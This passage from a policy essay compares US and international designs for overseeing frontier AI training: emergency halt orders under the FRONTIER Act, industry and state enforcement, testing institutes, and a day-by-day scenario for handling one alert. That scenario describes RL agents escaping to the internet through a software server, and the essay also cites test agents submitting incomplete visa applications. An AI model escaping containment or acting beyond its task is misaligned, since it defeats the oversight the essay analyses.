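The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would take effect when the developer receives it. The developer would normally have a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless there was no time. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and would have to get a decision within 30 days of asking. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to present enough evidence to support the order.

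A provisional order would last 45 days at most, and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding based on current facts. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could spend up to ten years in prison.

By default, an order would also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Otherwise, a company could halt a dangerous model but train a replacement on text the model had already generated.

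The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a developer because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would have made June's export controls harder to impose on that ground. An administration could still give a different reason, such as protecting trade secrets from foreign governments, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

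The Secretary, who works for the president, would decide whether to use the power. Assessors would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond. A president determined to stay ahead of China could let the referral go unanswered. Requiring the Secretary to answer in writing within two days, with a copy to Congress, would make inaction visible, though it would not force a halt.

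A different bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The FRONTIER Act is better suited to overseeing training because the Secretary of Commerce could act before the damage occurs.

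### An industry body

According to Lau and colleagues, Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering an independent AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that polices American brokers. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA, pay its fees and follow its rules. FINRA can demand their records, fine them or expel them, and is itself supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Clayton, a former chair of the commission, has pointed to its risk-management methods as a model for AI.

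An industry body could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and would not need Congress to fund it every year. Its compulsory fees would serve the same purpose as a common fund for evaluators.

However, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI version might begin with five. If they shared a $100 million budget equally, each would provide a fifth of it. The companies would also employ most of the experts the body needed to hire, so they could easily end up writing rules that suited them. The model could work if the law made membership compulsory, so that a company couldn't leave over a finding it disliked, and if a government supervisor could overrule the body.

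### State attorneys general and state laws

State attorneys general can already subpoena documents and ask a court to change a company's behaviour, powers that federal AI officials mostly lack. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how useful these powers are after an incident. But a lawsuit is a poor way to follow a training run, because a judge can take months to settle a dispute over documents, and a prosecutor's office seldom has staff who can interpret a checkpoint.

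States can also require safety reports and independent audits. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block new state requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the Act's targets. The Act's supporters want to avoid 50 different audits of the same model, which would waste scarce experts' time, but a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones.

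Under the bill, state attorneys general could request federal incident and assessment reports, and sue over violations of the reporting and assessment duties for up to $1 million a day. The bill would also preserve general state laws, so California's unfair competition and public nuisance claims would probably survive. A company would find it harder to influence a national reporting system with several prosecutors than one with a single prosecutor.

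### Testing institutes and voluntary promises

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models by agreement with developers. Neither can force a company to cooperate or to stop a training run. Developers may be more candid with testers who cannot fine them, much as pilots are when they report safety problems to NASA, which cannot penalize them. The institutes can also hire specialists and work with classified information.

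CAISI's position is less secure than its technical role deserves. Its director left in July after three months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier proposal from Obernolte and Trahan to establish the centre by law and give it $300 million over three years. A separate House Science Committee text would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within the Commerce Department. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the AI bills approved by that committee had reached the House floor.

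The White House Accord, which leading AI companies signed in late September, depends even more on goodwill. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called its principles "morally binding", but the Accord itself sets no legal penalty for breaking them.

Clayton seems to recognise the limits of this approach. He and the National Cyber Director lead a group working on how to implement the Accord. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he points to Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during tests, and says such cases are why the task force is considering mandatory reports.

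### How much should be compulsory

The administration has serious arguments for light regulation. If only American developers slow down, Chinese developers may still build the same capabilities, under a government less open about their dangers. Rushed legislation could also put the wrong tests into law. In WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, Trump says that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson says that Congress cannot rush AI legislation. Clayton adds that the government learns more through candid conversations with companies.

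These arguments are strongest against a broad power to halt training. A company could lose its place in the market because of a mistaken three-month halt, and officials would have little experience of making such decisions. The arguments are much weaker against access and reporting. A developer that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending test for very large companies spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI. If continuous assessment cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.6 per cent of the developer's AI spending, and most of the work could take place while training continued.

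Voluntary oversight is least reliable when competition is close. This is why Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. A common rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, at least in the countries that adopted it. Amodei responded to the June order by proposing that outside testing be mandatory and that governments have the power to block high-risk releases.

Despite the lack of regulation, Anthropic was subject to government control in June, and officials could choose the standard as they went along. A law with published conditions, deadlines and a right to a hearing might be less of a burden. It therefore seems reasonable for the law to require records, access and incident reports, and to keep the power to order a halt narrow and temporary until officials have more evidence about how to use it.

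The public seems to want more than voluntary promises. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey which found that 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The survey result doesn't show which institution lawmakers should choose.

### An international agency

An international agreement would address the worry about China most directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. National regulators would oversee their own companies, and the agency would check the regulators. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced AI chips.

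Belfield thinks the chip supply chain makes this feasible. Many of its steps can be done by only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear item has between six and 59 manufacturers. The regime could focus on five to ten AI developers. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be less compelling if better algorithms made compute less important. The growing role of reinforcement learning makes that a serious concern.

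The agency would be slow to build and could not stop a training run by itself. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and Trump said in September that he did not want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI. For the programs now under way, the practical first step is for national testing institutes to agree on common report formats and tests.

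### The designs compared

The first table compares legal powers. It treats the American bills as if Congress had passed them.

| Design | Can it compel evidence? | Does it see training? | Can it stop a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agencies under the June order | No | If the developer asks | No, though export controls can take a model off the market |
| Energy Department program | Yes, including weights and data | Through the records it requests | It can block release |
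| EU AI Office | Yes | Through documents and its own evaluations | It can restrict or withdraw a model in Europe |
| Commerce office with licensed assessors | Yes, most fully from very large developers | Continuously, through the assessors | Yes, for imminent catastrophe |
| Industry body | From its members | If its rules require this | Only if the law makes membership compulsory |
| State attorneys general | Yes, by subpoena | Usually after an incident | By persuading a court |
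| Testing institutes | No | By agreement | No |
| White House Accord | No | By agreement | No |
| International agency | From governments that join | Through national regulators | No |

Legal powers achieve little without the staff, money and independence to use them:

| Design | Expertise | Handling of secrets | Who pays | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agencies and Energy Department | Strong on hacking and weapons | Strong protection, little public information | Taxpayers | They want to use the models and stay ahead |
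| EU AI Office | Technical staff and a scientific panel | Must protect trade secrets | EU budget | Political and trade pressure |
| Commerce office with licensed assessors | Specialist firms, still scarce | Public reports with explained redactions | Probably developers | Assessors want developers to hire them again |
| Industry body | Could pay competitive salaries | Members may fear leaks to rivals | Members | A few companies provide most of the money |
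| State attorneys general | Strong on law, weaker on AI | Courts can seal documents | State taxpayers | Election campaigns |
| Testing institutes | Strong technical staff | Some staff with clearances | Taxpayers | They need the companies' cooperation |
| White House Accord | Depends on the auditor | Depends on the contract | Probably the companies | No outside authority can enforce it |
| International agency | Would have to recruit | Governments may withhold information | Member countries | Its most powerful members |

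No design is strong on every point. The Commerce design is the best for following a training run, but it needs security agencies to test for weapons capabilities and independent prosecutors to enforce the law.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists their majorities from January as at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

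Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not backed her changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These changes would remove a major objection from the states, but the bill could lose the Republican votes it needs.

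The areas of overlap are incident reporting and outside audits. At the conference Saxena covered, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and third-party auditing. Clayton's task force is considering mandatory reports. A narrow law on reporting and audits seems more likely than a new agency or a general power to stop training, though Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

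The elections will affect oversight before any bill passes. Committees under Democratic control can subpoena company records, and their incoming leaders have promised investigations. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress. Democrats also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Companies may therefore face more investigations next year under laws that don't mention training runs.

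### Dividing the tasks

Existing bodies could do most of the work without a new administration devoted to AI. The table gives a possible American division:

| Task | Body | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Register programs and keep their baselines | Commerce Department | A legal duty on developers to file plans for each program |
| Check compute and other declarations | CAISI, with help from Energy Department laboratories | A right to invoices, electricity readings and site visits |
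| Follow training and internal use | Licensed private assessors | Access by law and a common fund to pay them |
| Test for weapons and serious hacking | Energy Department laboratories and the NSA | A duty on developers to submit models, and a public summary of each result |
| Investigate serious incidents | The National Transportation Safety Board, with an AI team | A wider legal mandate |
| Order a halt | Secretary of Commerce | An emergency power with deadlines and court review |
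| Punish violations | FTC, Justice Department and state attorneys general | Access to incident reports, with protection for prompt near-miss reports |

In Europe, the AI Office could do more of these jobs itself, because it already has the power to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers. It would still benefit from leaving accident investigations to a separate body, as the United States does in aviation.

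Dividing the work keeps any one body from hiding a problem, but every handover takes time. It would help if the Commerce Department kept a single file on each program, and if serious alerts went to the assessor and the department at the same time. The Secretary of Commerce would then not have to rely only on the company's account.

### Following one alert through the system

Suppose a very large developer has completed the 90-day run on 50,000 chips described earlier and begun a 50-day RL stage. On day 20, its monitor detects that agents have reached the internet through a server that supplies them with software. The agents have damaged nothing. The FRONTIER Act is in force, and a licensed assessor has access to the run.

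| Day | What should happen | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Staff receive the alert and pause the run | They treat the server as an ordinary security fault and continue |
| 22 | The assessor concludes that its last favourable report is no longer valid | Nobody has shown it the alert or the transcripts |
| 23 | The developer's 72-hour incident report reaches the Commerce Department | The company argues that it never lost control of the model |
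| 29 | Last day for the assessor's supplementary report | The assessor waits for more evidence before reaching its conclusion |
| 36 | Last day for the developer to describe its repairs | It promises repairs without a completion date |
| 43 | Last day for the assessor's opinion on those repairs | It can't test them because the developer is still changing the server |
| 50 | Last day for the developer to send its response and that opinion to the department | The RL stage is over |

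If the developer's staff let the run continue on day 20, this ordinary route could take until the last day of the stage. By then, at a million attempts a day, the model would have made 30 million more attempts, and the government would have a complete account of the problem, but nobody would have ordered the company to stop it.

The emergency route is faster, but it requires somebody to judge that catastrophe is imminent. If the assessor does so on day 22, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce by day 25. If the Secretary then asks the NSA for a classified test and issues a provisional order on day 32, the developer could wait until day 42 to request a hearing, and the decision might not come until day 72. The provisional order would expire on day 77, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the run could resume.

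The Secretary might be unable to act when agents have reached the internet but done no harm, because they may not present an imminent risk of 50 deaths. A sensible engineer would still stop the run to find out how they escaped, but the FRONTIER Act provides no lesser power for this situation. One solution would be to let the assessor require a pause of up to 72 hours after a confirmed escape. Three days is 6 per cent of the 50-day stage. The developer would have to explain in writing why it was safe to restart.

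Commerce staff could use those three days to search other developers' reports for the same fault. If a second company had used the same server template, staff could warn it before its agents found the fault. This would work only if the first company named its supplier in its report. The FRONTIER Act does not explicitly require that, but the Under Secretary could require it by regulation.
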